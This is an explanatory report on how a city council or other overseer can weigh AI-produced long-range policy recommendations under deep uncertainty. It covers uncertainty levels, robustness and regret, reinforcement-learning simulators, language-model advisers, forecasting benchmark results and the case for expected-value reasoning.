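# Overseeing AI policy recommendations when their consequences cannot be forecast well

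## What is an overseer deciding when a policy's effects cannot be forecast?

AI systems now draft public policies as well as analyse them, and it will take decades to learn whether some of those policies worked. An overseer has to decide what to do with such a recommendation long before then. The overseer can be a city council, a minister, a regulator, or anyone else with the authority to accept, amend, delay or reject what an AI system proposes. Most of the tools for making this decision come from decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), a family of planning methods that analysts have used in water supply, flood defence and climate policy, where long-range forecasts were a problem well before AI systems arrived.

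Suppose a city's water department asks an AI system for a fifty-year plan. The system recommends enlarging one reservoir, replacing the leakiest mains, raising prices slowly and postponing a water-recycling plant until the 2050s. The plan comes with a cost estimate, a forecast in which rainfall stays close to today's pattern, and several hundred pages of supporting analysis. The council has until the end of the budget year to respond. The plan depends mainly on rainfall in the 2060s and 2070s, and few council members will still be in office when the city learns whether the forecast was right.

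The city is fictional, but AI tools like those in the example exist. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) describes AI methods that forecast water demand, help to run reservoirs and simulate multiple scenarios. *Virginia Tech researchers' AI model is meant to manage water use* (Cardinal News, 2026) reports on a model that traces cause and effect among water availability, crop needs, chip factories and regional basins. Its makers want to help policymakers manage the competition for water between farms and chip factories.

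### The possible responses

The council can accept the plan as it stands. It can amend the plan, for example by bringing the recycling plant forward ten years, but the system has not analysed the amended version, so someone should redo the analysis. It can also try part of the plan on a small scale. Small trials work well enough for prices or leak repair, which one district can test for a few years, but hardly at all for a reservoir.

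The council can also delay, but whether that helps depends on what it is waiting for. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, separate ignorance that research can reduce from ignorance that it can't, and add that new knowledge sometimes increases uncertainty by exposing complications nobody had noticed. Two more years of groundwater surveys may show how fast the aquifer refills, but waiting two years will not settle what the climate will be in 2070. Walker and colleagues also describe a more active kind of delay, in which policymakers and stakeholders send the analysis back to the problem-framing stage, for reasons such as a poor framing or results that are too uncertain, unreliable, biased or loaded with value judgements.

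Finally, the council can reject the plan. This is less safe than it looks, because the city would then keep its old reservoir, pipes and prices for the next fifty years, and nobody can forecast how those will do either. The existing system has a track record, which is an advantage over a proposal on paper, but that record comes from the climate and population of the past, and the future of both is in doubt. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) observed in *Shaping the Future* that uncertainty can defeat methods such as cost-benefit analysis, and that people then often do nothing or take steps that worsen the long-term outlook.

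The overseer is comparing several courses of action, including the present one, and the consequences of all of them are unknown. The overseer is also deciding where to put the burden of proof. A council that demands proof for the new plan but not for the old one has already largely decided in favor of the old one.

### Risk, ignorance and what lies between

Uncertainty causes less trouble when people can measure it. The economist Frank Knight drew the standard distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure because they know, from calculation or past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for what they cannot measure, generally because the situation is too unusual to have a group of similar cases. For example, an insurer with records on a hundred thousand houses faces risk,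 while a city choosing its water supply for 2076 faces uncertainty because both the city and the half-century ahead are unique.

Knight added a caveat that applies to AI advice. He wrote that when somebody faces a single case on its own, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because people turn their opinion into odds and feel towards it as they would towards any other odds. An AI system can do the same, and will give a percentage chance of a very dry 2060s if asked. The council can't tell from the percentage alone which of Knight's two situations it is in. It needs to know whether the number came from a long run of comparable cases or from something closer to an opinion.

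In 1957 the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa distinguished certainty, risk and uncertainty in the way that many textbooks do. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful" (Luce and Raiffa, quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad 2022, *Tough enough?*).

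That last class is too broad to be much use to a planner. It includes both a council that has twenty climate models but no agreed way to weigh them and a council that has no idea what it is dealing with. Walker and colleagues divided the range from perfect knowledge to none into levels. The examples below are additions to their scheme.

| Level | What people know | Policy example |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Everything, precisely. Nobody reaches this; it marks the end of the scale. | The nearest thing is a fixed-rate municipal bond, where the city knows each year's repayment |
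| Statistical uncertainty | The possible outcomes and their odds | Deciding how many repair crews to employ, from decades of records on burst mains |
| Scenario uncertainty | What might happen, without enough grasp of the mechanisms to attach odds | Sizing a reservoir when climate models disagree about regional rainfall |
| Recognised ignorance | That they do not understand the basic relationships, so that even scenarios rest on weak science | Setting a limit for a new industrial chemical in groundwater before anyone has studied its long-term effects |
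| Total ignorance | Not even that something is missing | Approving CFC refrigerants in the 1930s, decades before anyone suspected harm to the ozone layer |

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau et al., 2019) uses a numbered version of the scale with different labels. Level 1 covers matters so predictable that nobody measures the uncertainty, such as rubbish collection. Level 2 covers cases with usable probabilities, such as choosing a queue at the supermarket. At Level 3, people can name a few plausible futures but not their odds, so they take precautions, such as leaving an umbrella in the car. Level 4 is deep uncertainty. It covers situations where people can still put bounds on a large number of plausible futures (4a) and situations where they know only that they don't know (4b).

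The definition that most of the field uses comes from RAND, the American research organisation. For Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, deep uncertainty exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the models that describe how the main forces at work relate to one another;
- the probabilities of the key variables in those models;
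- how to value the possible outcomes.

In the city, hydrologists may disagree about how the aquifer responds to pumping (a question of models) and how likely a twenty-year drought is (a question of probabilities). Farmers and householders may disagree about who should lose water first, which is a question of values. Under this definition, Level 3 on the numbered scale would also count as deep uncertainty, since nobody at that level can supply probabilities. The literature therefore uses the term inconsistently, but a fifty-year water plan qualifies under either definition.

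Two features of the RAND definition matter a lot for AI advice. First, it covers disagreement between the parties. Two hydrologists can each be quite sure of the odds of a long drought and still leave the council in deep uncertainty, because they are sure of different odds. Unless the parties have good reason to defer to an AI system, its confident forecast only adds another forecast to the dispute. Second, the definition includes values. A perfect forecast of how much water each plan delivers would do nothing to settle the quarrel between farmers and householders.

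Even under deep uncertainty, the council can list many ways the next fifty years might go, work out roughly how each plan would fare in each of them, and look for the conditions under which a plan would fail. This gives it usable knowledge without requiring agreed probabilities. Walker and colleagues borrow an example to show how planning changes under such uncertainty. Captain Cook could chart his voyage around the globe years in advance, while Lewis and Clark, who had no maps of the American West they were crossing, knew that they would meet forks in the road but not where or when. They conclude that very uncertain situations call for plans that succeed in a variety of situations or that people can easily modify on the way.

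### A worked example

Suppose the council asks for alternatives to the AI system's recommendation and ends up with three plans. The tuned plan is the original, which the system fitted closely to its forecast of a climate like today's. The mixed plan combines smaller works with conservation and an earlier, modest recycling plant. The large works are a big desalination plant and new storage, both expensive and built early.

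Analysts then score each plan in four futures, from 0 (disastrous) to 100 (as good as anyone could hope for). A future is one complete set of assumptions about the world under which they can calculate a policy's results, and the ensemble is the set of all the futures they test. The figures in this example are invented.

| Plan | Wet | As now | Dry | Very dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned plan | 60 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
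| Mixed plan | 55 | 70 | 65 | 45 |
| Large works | 20 | 40 | 75 | 80 |

Four columns and one score are enough to define the terms, but a real study would have far more columns. Lempert and colleagues recommend ensembles of hundreds to millions of scenarios. Robust Decision Making (RDM), the method they developed at RAND, runs policies through such ensembles to find where they fail. A real study would also keep several scores separate, because readers cannot tell from a single number how much weight a shortage was given compared with a higher bill.

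The expected value of a plan is the average of its results over all the futures, with each result weighted by the probability of that future:

expected value = (probability of wet × result in wet) + (probability of as now × result in as now) + … and so on for every future.

If the four futures are equally likely, the tuned plan has an expected value of (60 + 100 + 40 + 0) ÷ 4 = 50. If the as-now future has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, the same plan has an expected value of 6 + 70 + 4 + 0 = 80. The reservoir and the pipes are the same in both calculations, and only the probabilities differ. Under risk, the council could use records to decide which probabilities to use, but under deep uncertainty people disagree about them.

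Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done there:

regret = best result in that future − this plan's result in that future.

In the very dry future, the large works do best, at 80, so the tuned plan's regret is 80 − 0 = 80. In the as-now future, the tuned plan is the best option, so its regret is zero. Calculating regret doesn't require probabilities, but it does depend on which plans are listed. Adding a better plan raises the regret of the others, even though their results stay the same.

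Satisficing means choosing a plan that meets a set standard, without looking for the best. If the council accepts any score of 50 or more, the tuned plan meets the standard in the wet and as-now futures and misses it in the dry and very dry ones. Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish between a plan that is satisfactory in one future, because it does well enough there, and a plan that is robustly satisfactory, because it does well enough across a suitably wide range of futures. Robustness is therefore how well a plan performs across the ensemble by some stated measure, such as the share of futures in which it scores at least 50. Setting the standard is a value judgment that the council has to make.

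Reversibility is how cheaply and quickly people can undo or change a policy and its effects. The table omits it and presents each plan as a single, permanent choice, although the three plans would differ a good deal in reversibility. A council can repeal a price rise at its next meeting and can expand or shrink a conservation programme from year to year, but it cannot recover the money spent on a desalination plant.

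From these definitions come three rules that an overseer might follow:

- Optimizing: choose the plan with the highest expected value on one set of probabilities.
- Robust satisficing: choose the plan that meets the standard across the widest range of futures or probability assignments.
- Keeping the plan reversible: choose the plan that the city can most cheaply and quickly change as it learns more.

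Each rule requires something different from the people who apply it. To optimize, they need probabilities they are prepared to defend. To satisfice robustly, they need a standard for acceptable outcomes and an ensemble of scenarios wide enough to include the problems that actually occur. To keep a plan reversible, the city needs an estimate of what changing course would cost and a government that will change course when necessary.

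### What AI changes

Planners faced all of this before AI systems wrote any plans. The method Lempert and colleagues set out in 2003 assumed that people would form hypotheses about good strategies and computers would search huge numbers of scenarios for counterexamples. AI systems now do some of the work that method left to people. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn stakeholders' plain descriptions of a problem into a working simulation for planning under deep uncertainty, and got acceptable results on two test problems after a few rounds of human correction. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, thinks it highly likely that AI agents will search for evidence and compile the first draft of a submission. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) reports experiments that prompt agents to write policy statements with percentage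 budgets attached, and then to write new ones in light of what the representatives said.

A system can now propose and refine far more options than any council could read. The council in the example looked at three plans, but the system may have used some rule to discard three thousand others before making its recommendation. If it ranked plans by expected value on its own forecast, a plan that was slightly worse on average but far easier to reverse may never have reached the council. An overseer who looks only at the finished recommendation has therefore accepted whatever rule was used to select it, possibly without knowing that other rules could have been used.

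The council may also be unable to inspect the AI system's reasons. It can keep asking its chief engineer why the recycling plant comes so late. An AI system may answer the same question fluently, but the council may have no way to check whether the answer describes what actually produced the recommendation. A paper from IE University on AI in policymaking lists reduced transparency among the risks of badly governed systems. This would matter less if the council could check the forecasts against results, but for a fifty-year plan the results come too late to help. Pei and colleagues recommend using language models as decision aids, not stand-alone planners, because their output is unreliable in long-horizon planning. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, which newer models have surpassed, so this unreliability may become less of a concern. But even a more capable model would have to plan without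 agreed probabilities for future outcomes or agreement within the council about values.

A single AI system could advise many governments at once. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI chatbots influence governments?* used public registers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which show specific AI tools that the three governments have developed or bought. Knight pointed out that uncertainty shrinks when people group many cases together, because errors in different directions tend to cancel. Fifty cities that hire fifty engineering firms get some of that protection. Some will build too much and others too little, and the cities can learn from one another's mistakes. If all fifty take their plans from the same system and it has underestimated the chance of a long drought, they will all be short of water in the same decade.

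## How do AI systems produce policy recommendations, and can their forecasts be checked?

The city council in the example received a finished plan, which an AI system could have produced in one of two main ways. An algorithm could have tested many plans in a computer simulation of the city and kept the one that scored best. Or a language model could have read engineering reports, rainfall records and council minutes and written a recommendation. The council should find out which method was used, because the two go wrong in different places.

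### Searching for a policy inside a simulation

Most recent work on the first route uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical score and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. To apply this to policy, people first write a simulator, a set of equations for how the economy, the climate or the traffic responds to government action. They choose what the algorithm can change, such as tax rates or the height of a seawall, and write an objective, a formula that scores each simulated history. The algorithm proposes a policy, the simulator computes its effects, and the objective scores the result. This cycle repeats, sometimes millions of times. The recommendation is the policy with the best score.

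The best-known early example is a tax experiment, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021). It simulates a small world in which four or ten people gather stone and wood, trade, and build houses for money. A simulated government sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years and shares out the revenue equally. The people learn to get the most after-tax income for the least work, the government learns to raise social welfare, and each keeps adjusting to the other. The design was meant to get around the Lucas critique, an old argument in economics that data gathered under one policy are a poor guide to how people will behave under another.

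Zheng and colleagues first tried the method on a much simpler economy, for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had worked out a formula for the best taxes. The algorithm arrived at almost the same taxes. In the more complex economy with four people, it did over 8% better than Saez's formula on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes, and over 12% better on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten people, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. Saez's formula treats each taxpayer's response as independent, but these people traded with one another. When the tax rate on the second-highest income bracket went up, the best builder bought less stone and wood, so the poorest gatherers lost income even though they did not pay that rate. High earners also learned to move income between years to reduce their tax bills.

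An overseer would have found the winning tax schedule hard to defend in public. On average, it set the highest rates for middle incomes and low rates for the brackets on either side, and it changed with the map, the number of people and the definition of welfare. Zheng and colleagues wrote that these economies were too complex for an intuitive explanation to be possible. They also wrote that the results were not ready to use as real-world policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), includes a similar warning.

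Researchers have since studied real places. In *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation*, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared conventional designs for Manhattan's seawalls with a strategy that keeps learning from observed sea-level rise. The learning strategy lowered the expected net cost by 6 to 36% under moderate emissions and by 9 to 77% under high emissions. It also performed better when decision-makers had wrong information about the state of the climate. But each range applies within one emissions scenario, and the calculation does not determine how likely each scenario is.

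### How deep uncertainty gets into the simulation

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts two research cultures. Economists spend most of their effort working out how the world behaves, then derive the best policy from that. Engineers usually take the world's behaviour and the objective as given and concentrate on computing the best action. Reinforcement learning comes from the engineering culture. Rawat lists its reliance on accurate simulators among its main limits, and adds that an algorithm can settle on a poor policy without any sign that it has done so.

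A flood study from Copenhagen shows how many assumptions a simulator can contain. *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Adaptation* (Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to plan flood protection for the inner city's streets from 2024 to 2100. Its simulator links four models. The first draws one rainfall event a year from official projections, the second calculates where the water collects, the third reroutes 84,000 trips by car, by bicycle and on foot, and the fourth estimates the cost of the damage and delay. The trips come from a national travel survey and the street network from a July 2024 map. Nobody seems to have measured how floodwater slows cyclists, so the team drew a curve for them between those for drivers and walkers. They valued a cancelled trip at 80% of its normal cost because published estimates range from 50 to 100%.

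Each of these choices is reasonable, and Costa and colleagues state them openly. They also tested what happens when the city plans for one climate and gets another. Even so, the highest-scoring plan is best on the assumption that all of these guesses hold in Copenhagen for 76 years.

A simulator can also contain software errors. In *GCAM-Gym*, Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2026) had seven methods search for a global carbon-price path from 2025 to 2060, using a model that links energy, water, land, the economy and the climate. They later found faults in the software. In one comparison, leaving out a faulty checking routine changed a policy's temperature reading for 2060 from −0.66°C to 1.96°C. Anyone would question the first figure, but a fault that shifted the result by a fifth of a degree might have gone unnoticed, and a search that rewards low temperatures will tend to select policies whose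 temperatures are understated by such errors. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether the faults changed the ranking of the seven methods, and say that finding out would require new runs on a corrected system.

The objective causes a different sort of trouble. Zhang and colleagues used this one, in which every term is a penalty and a score closer to zero is better:

score = 0.40 × climate + 0.30 × cost + 0.15 × equity + 0.15 × electricity-price stability

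The formulas behind the words on the right are narrower than the government concerns those words suggest. "Cost" is carbon-tax revenue as a share of output, not what people lose. "Equity" compares emissions per person in five world regions and leaves out who pays for the policy. One controller, trained on a simplified stand-in for the climate model, never raised the carbon price above zero and missed the 2°C target in all ten runs. It still scored −0.850, better than the −0.900 of a standard search method that found a policy meeting the target every time. An overseer who saw only the scores would have ranked the controller that missed the target above the method that met it.

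The weights matter just as much when the simulator works properly. *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Solar PV Policy Design under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a solar-panel policy with a weight of 0.5 on public spending produced about 4,145 adopters for €41.73 million, while one with a weight of 2.0 produced 2,682 adopters for €7.27 million. The two policies also used different learning algorithms. The additional 1,463 adopters cost about €23,600 each. Whoever set the weight had to judge whether that was worth paying, which depends on what else the government could do with the money and how much it wants solar panels.

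People's reactions to a policy are probably the hardest part to simulate. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026), four simulated countries proposed climate agreements to one another and then chose whether to keep them. Without penalties, the countries took advantage of one another's efforts. A moderate penalty stopped the violations. A high penalty discouraged large promises, and the highest average commitment the countries accepted fell from 0.83 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A planner who assumed that promises were fixed would not have predicted this drop. But the four countries were identical, unlike real ones, and Moll-Elsborg and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, not an evaluation of real policy.

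Some researchers now use language models to simulate the public. In *LLM Economist* (2025), up to 100 language-model characters decide how much to work while a planner model sets their taxes. The characters' skills never change, and they adjust their work at once when taxes change. Using language models may produce livelier behaviour than equations do, but the simulation then depends on how closely the characters resemble real taxpayers. Schück, in *A perspective on using large language models for human data*, urges caution about similar substitutions in water research. Calibrating a simulator to real data would help. Among the tax simulators compared in *EconGym* (2025), TaxAI is calibrated this way, but the AI Economist, EconoJax and EconAgent are not.

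### Advice from a language model

The second route may not use a simulator. Someone gives a language model a question and some documents, and the model writes an answer based on them and on patterns from its training text. It may also run calculations or call other software, so the routes can overlap. In one of the seven methods Zhang and colleagues tested, a language model generated the first ten carbon-price schedules and a conventional search continued from those.

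In *Agentic LLM Framework for Adaptive Decision Discourse*, Dolant and Kumar (2025) had language-model characters, including a mayor, a community advocate and an environmental scientist, discuss an imaginary flood in a Midwestern township. The characters could call in more experts when they lacked knowledge, and the discussion produced a list of recommended measures with their advantages and drawbacks. In early trials, the characters' knowledge overlapped so much that their discussion added little, so Dolant and Kumar used narrower instructions and more specialised characters. Even so, the members of such a panel are less independent than their job titles suggest, because one model's training can shape them all.

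The language-model study closest to the council's problem is *Can large language models replicate human decision-making in water system management?* (Arnold, Giuliani and Castelletti, 2025), which gave a model control of a reservoir. Each month, the model decided how to allocate water to users downstream, with no training examples for the task. The study measured the volume of users' water shortages and compared the model with two forms of dynamic programming, a standard method that works backwards from future results to find the best decision at each step. The deterministic form treats future inflows as known, while the stochastic form gives them probabilities.

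The model hedged, which in reservoir management means accepting a small shortage now to reduce the risk of a severe one later. It sometimes did better than the traditional methods, particularly when conditions changed. Arnold and colleagues also read the model's written reasoning for each decision and found sophisticated quantitative arguments and an understanding of risk.

This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can make sensible operating decisions for a reservoir under uncertainty. An operator makes a choice every month, sees the new water level, and can correct a mistake the month after. Shortages are also easy to measure. But the council has to decide whether to enlarge the reservoir, which is a single choice with a fifty-year result, and the people affected disagree about what should count as a good result.

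Deep uncertainty affects this route through the training data. Text about water planning comes mostly from the climate, prices and politics of the past, and a model trained on it may repeat the usual advice after conditions have changed. The reservoir result suggests that models can adapt, at least when the change shows up in the information they receive each month. The objective is harder to find than in a simulation, because nobody has to write down a weight for cost or fairness. The balance comes from the wording of the request, the choice of documents and the developer's training decisions. The model's assumption about how farmers will react to higher prices may also never be stated. The council can at least ask the model to write down its weights and assumptions, and then debate them.

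Even summarising involves such choices. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge tested four ways of finding the main themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI, as Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*.

| Method | What it produced | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The deepest reading, including assumptions the texts left unstated | Everything |
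| Statistical topic model | 14 rough topics, without quotations | Interpreted the topics |
| Custom version of GPT-4 with a written protocol | 713 labelled points, each with a quotation | Checked the output and built 12 themes from it |
| Script that sent every document to a GPT model | 473 labelled points and 57 overlapping themes | Set the rules that merged 57 themes into 9 |

The script's output depended heavily on people, although it looked like the most automatic way to use a language model. Turobov and Coyle wrote the rules for merging the themes, and with different rules a minister might have read about a different set of nine themes. They used a 2024 model, and newer ones would probably miss less context and handle long documents better. As they point out, a better model would still not settle who writes the rules or who is accountable for the result. They recommend that an accountable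 official approve the method each department uses.

### What governments do with the advice

Governments use AI widely in 2026, but most of the uses they have described publicly fall short of asking a system for a fifty-year plan. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) reports that nearly all governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have adopted AI to help meet people's expectations of public services. It also describes a shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act with more autonomy. Turobov and Coyle write that civil servants increasingly use language models to read and analyse policy documents. The Institute for Government predicts that AI agents will go a step further and write the first draft of a submission.

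Summarising evidence, recommending a policy and carrying one out are separate jobs. An official can check a summary against the documents, but a recommendation also contains a forecast and a judgment about what matters, and the official can't confirm either from the documents alone. Clear public examples of a government adopting a long-range policy because an AI system recommended it are hard to find. The simulation studies don't count as examples, because their makers present them as research or decision support, and several explicitly warn against using the results as policy.

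Officials can move from using an AI system to summarise evidence to relying on it for recommendations without noticing. If a model reduces 400 consultation responses to nine themes and then lists three options, an official who picks one has already accepted much of a recommendation. Reviewers may also defer to the system more than they realise.

The human process that AI advice would join or replace isn't always good either. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls that during her time in the British government she more than once saw "four blokes from the same school" make a policy overnight in Downing Street. She argues for using new tools in policymaking and for doing it well. An AI system that listed obvious questions about delivery might improve on a process like that, even if it couldn't forecast anything beyond the next election.

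### How well AI systems forecast

Knowing that a system forecasts well would still help the overseer a great deal. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test comparing AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices.

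The Brier score is a standard measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower scores are better. In October 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* scored 0.101, while superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute projected that the best models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

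ForecastBench later switched to a scale on which always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The leaderboard for 20 April 2026, reproduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), put the superforecasters' median at 70.9 and the best AI system, Cassi AI's, at 67.9. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data gave no good evidence that either was better.

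Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes this. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts all come from one exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute has to use statistics to compare newer systems with the 2024 forecasts, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A second series of contests does use live opponents. The forecasting platform Metaculus pits a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) published the latest scores on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means the professionals did better.

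| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer difference is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), and four of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every bot. But two contests with different rules and different human opponents produced similar results for the best systems, so those results are probably right.

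On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at 527 forecasters in August and found that 442 had done worse than the price they were shown and none had clearly beaten it, nor had the superforecasters. Nobody trades contracts on the city's rainfall in 2070, so an AI system forecasting it for a policy recommendation would have no such price to start from.

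### Why success over months says little about decades

The horizons in these contests are short. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. The human forecasts date from 2024, so no resolved question in that comparison can have run for much more than two years. The Metaculus summer questions resolved within months.

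A forecasting record also needs a fair number of cases. Suppose the council wants to know whether events the system gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time or only half the time. With 25 independent cases, the standard error of the observed share is about ten percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 25) = 0.1), which is just about enough to tell the two apart. A system that answers questions about next month can collect 25 results quickly. Collecting 25 results for fifty-year water plans would take 25 cities and half a century. Even 25 cities might be too few, because neighbouring cities share droughts and their results aren't independent.

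People's long-range forecasts have the same problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 near-term questions that could be scored by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, so the results don't show whose longer-term forecasts deserve more trust.

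Asking a model in 2026 to forecast the last fifty years from what people knew in 1976 is a quick but unreliable test, because its training data includes what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this kind of leakage as a reason to distrust studies in which AI systems seem to beat superforecasters on questions that have already resolved. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1976, but that would be a different model from the one that advises the council.

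A policy's results may also be hard to interpret when they arrive. Gilbert describes a British probation reform of 2014 that paid private companies according to whether offenders committed new crimes. The reoffending data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The government had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Two years was too long to wait for usable data, and the problem would be far worse for a reservoir.

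Tournament questions also differ from policy questions because their outcomes don't usually depend on the forecasts. A forecaster on Metaculus doesn't affect whether a central bank cuts interest rates next month. The council, however, will use its forecasts to choose between the tuned plan, the mixed plan and the large works. It will build only one, so the forecasts for the other two will never resolve. Engineers could later feed the actual rainfall into a model of the unbuilt plans, but that would test the forecasts against another model. The choice can also make the original forecast wrong, because cheap and plentiful water may attract new residents and factories that increase demand.

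Forecasters with good short-range records can also do badly when the world changes quickly. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer. ForecastBench uses superforecasters' accuracy as its standard. Since they can misjudge a fast-moving subject over 18 months, matching their accuracy is weak evidence that an AI system can forecast consequences in 2076.

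Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where people can verify the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. Developers can check a forecast of next month's interest rate against a clear answer and use the result to improve a system, but a fifty-year water plan gives them almost no such feedback, so progress on short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term plans.

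### The case that forecasting will catch up

Many people who follow AI forecasting expect more from it, and so far they have been right about the speed of progress. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports and believes a founder's account of an AI system that turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who was a sceptic a year earlier, now thinks AI forecasters are nearly as good as the best human forecasters. He works with a company that builds an AI forecaster, but the Metaculus scores support his view.

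On this view, some of what planners now call deep uncertainty comes from a shortage of experts' time. A city might have one hydrologist with a week to spare to estimate how fast its aquifer refills. An AI system could read every relevant study, run thousands of simulations and produce probabilities that hold up when people check them. Part of the problem would then become ordinary risk, which the council could handle as an insurer would. If farmers, householders and engineers all came to trust the same forecaster, they would also disagree less about the probabilities.

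This seems right for the parts of a plan that produce results soon and often. The city could check forecasts of burst mains, household demand after a price rise, or groundwater levels within a year or two, and a system that did well on them would earn some trust on those subjects. The council could require such forecasts, with dates and probabilities, before considering the plan.

It is less convincing for the climate of the 2070s, which depends partly on decisions that governments and companies haven't made yet. Agreement wouldn't help much there either, since the parties could all trust the same mistaken forecaster. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, warned that when a problem is opaque, people want AI advice more and are less able to spot its mistakes, so their trust can grow without evidence. He saw no positive evidence at the time that AI tools could reason better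 than people under uncertainty. The tournaments have weakened that claim for short-range questions, but his warning still applies to a fifty-year plan, where a poor forecast and a good one may look the same until long after the council has voted.

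## When is it right to choose the option with the highest expected value?

Nobody can forecast the 2070s well, but the council could make its best guess at how likely each future is and choose the plan with the highest expected value. The philosopher John Broome recommends this for climate policy. He accepts that the evidence doesn't settle all the probabilities, but his advice, which Mogensen and Thorstad quote, is to stick with expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values".

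### The case for optimizing

The main argument for choosing the option with the highest expected value is about consistency. Broome (2012), in *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change*, bases it on axioms that define consistent preferences rather than on intuitions about particular cases. He adds that the axioms still apply where there are no objective probabilities.

One axiom is transitivity. If the council prefers the mixed plan to the tuned plan, and the large works to the mixed plan, it should also prefer the large works to the tuned plan. If it preferred the tuned plan instead, it would pay a small fee to switch from the tuned plan to the mixed plan, another to switch to the large works, and a third to switch back to the tuned plan, ending up where it started after paying three fees. Another axiom is the sure-thing principle, under which the choice between two plans should depend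 only on the futures where their results differ. If two plans do equally well in every wet future, the council should compare them only in the other futures.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey these axioms and a few technical ones chooses as if they had one set of probabilities and one scale of value, and picked the option with the highest expected value. Economists call this kind of value "utility", so the theory is usually called expected utility theory.

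A similar argument applies to the probabilities. Suppose the council puts the chance of a dry decade at 60% and the chance of a non-dry one at 50%. On those odds, it should be willing to pay $600,000 for a contract that pays $1 million if the decade is dry, and $500,000 for one that pays $1 million if it isn't. If it bought both, it would spend $1.1 million and get back $1 million whether or not the decade was dry.

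Even if a council refuses to state any probabilities, other people can work out what its choice implies about them. In the earlier table of results, the tuned plan beats the mixed plan by 5 points in the wet future and 30 in the as-now future, but loses by 25 in the dry future and 45 in the very dry one. If the wet future is too unlikely to matter and the two dry ones are equally likely, the tuned plan has the higher expected value only when the as-now future has a probability above about 54%. A council that votes for the tuned plan is acting as though it believed something like that, and someone should ask whether it does.

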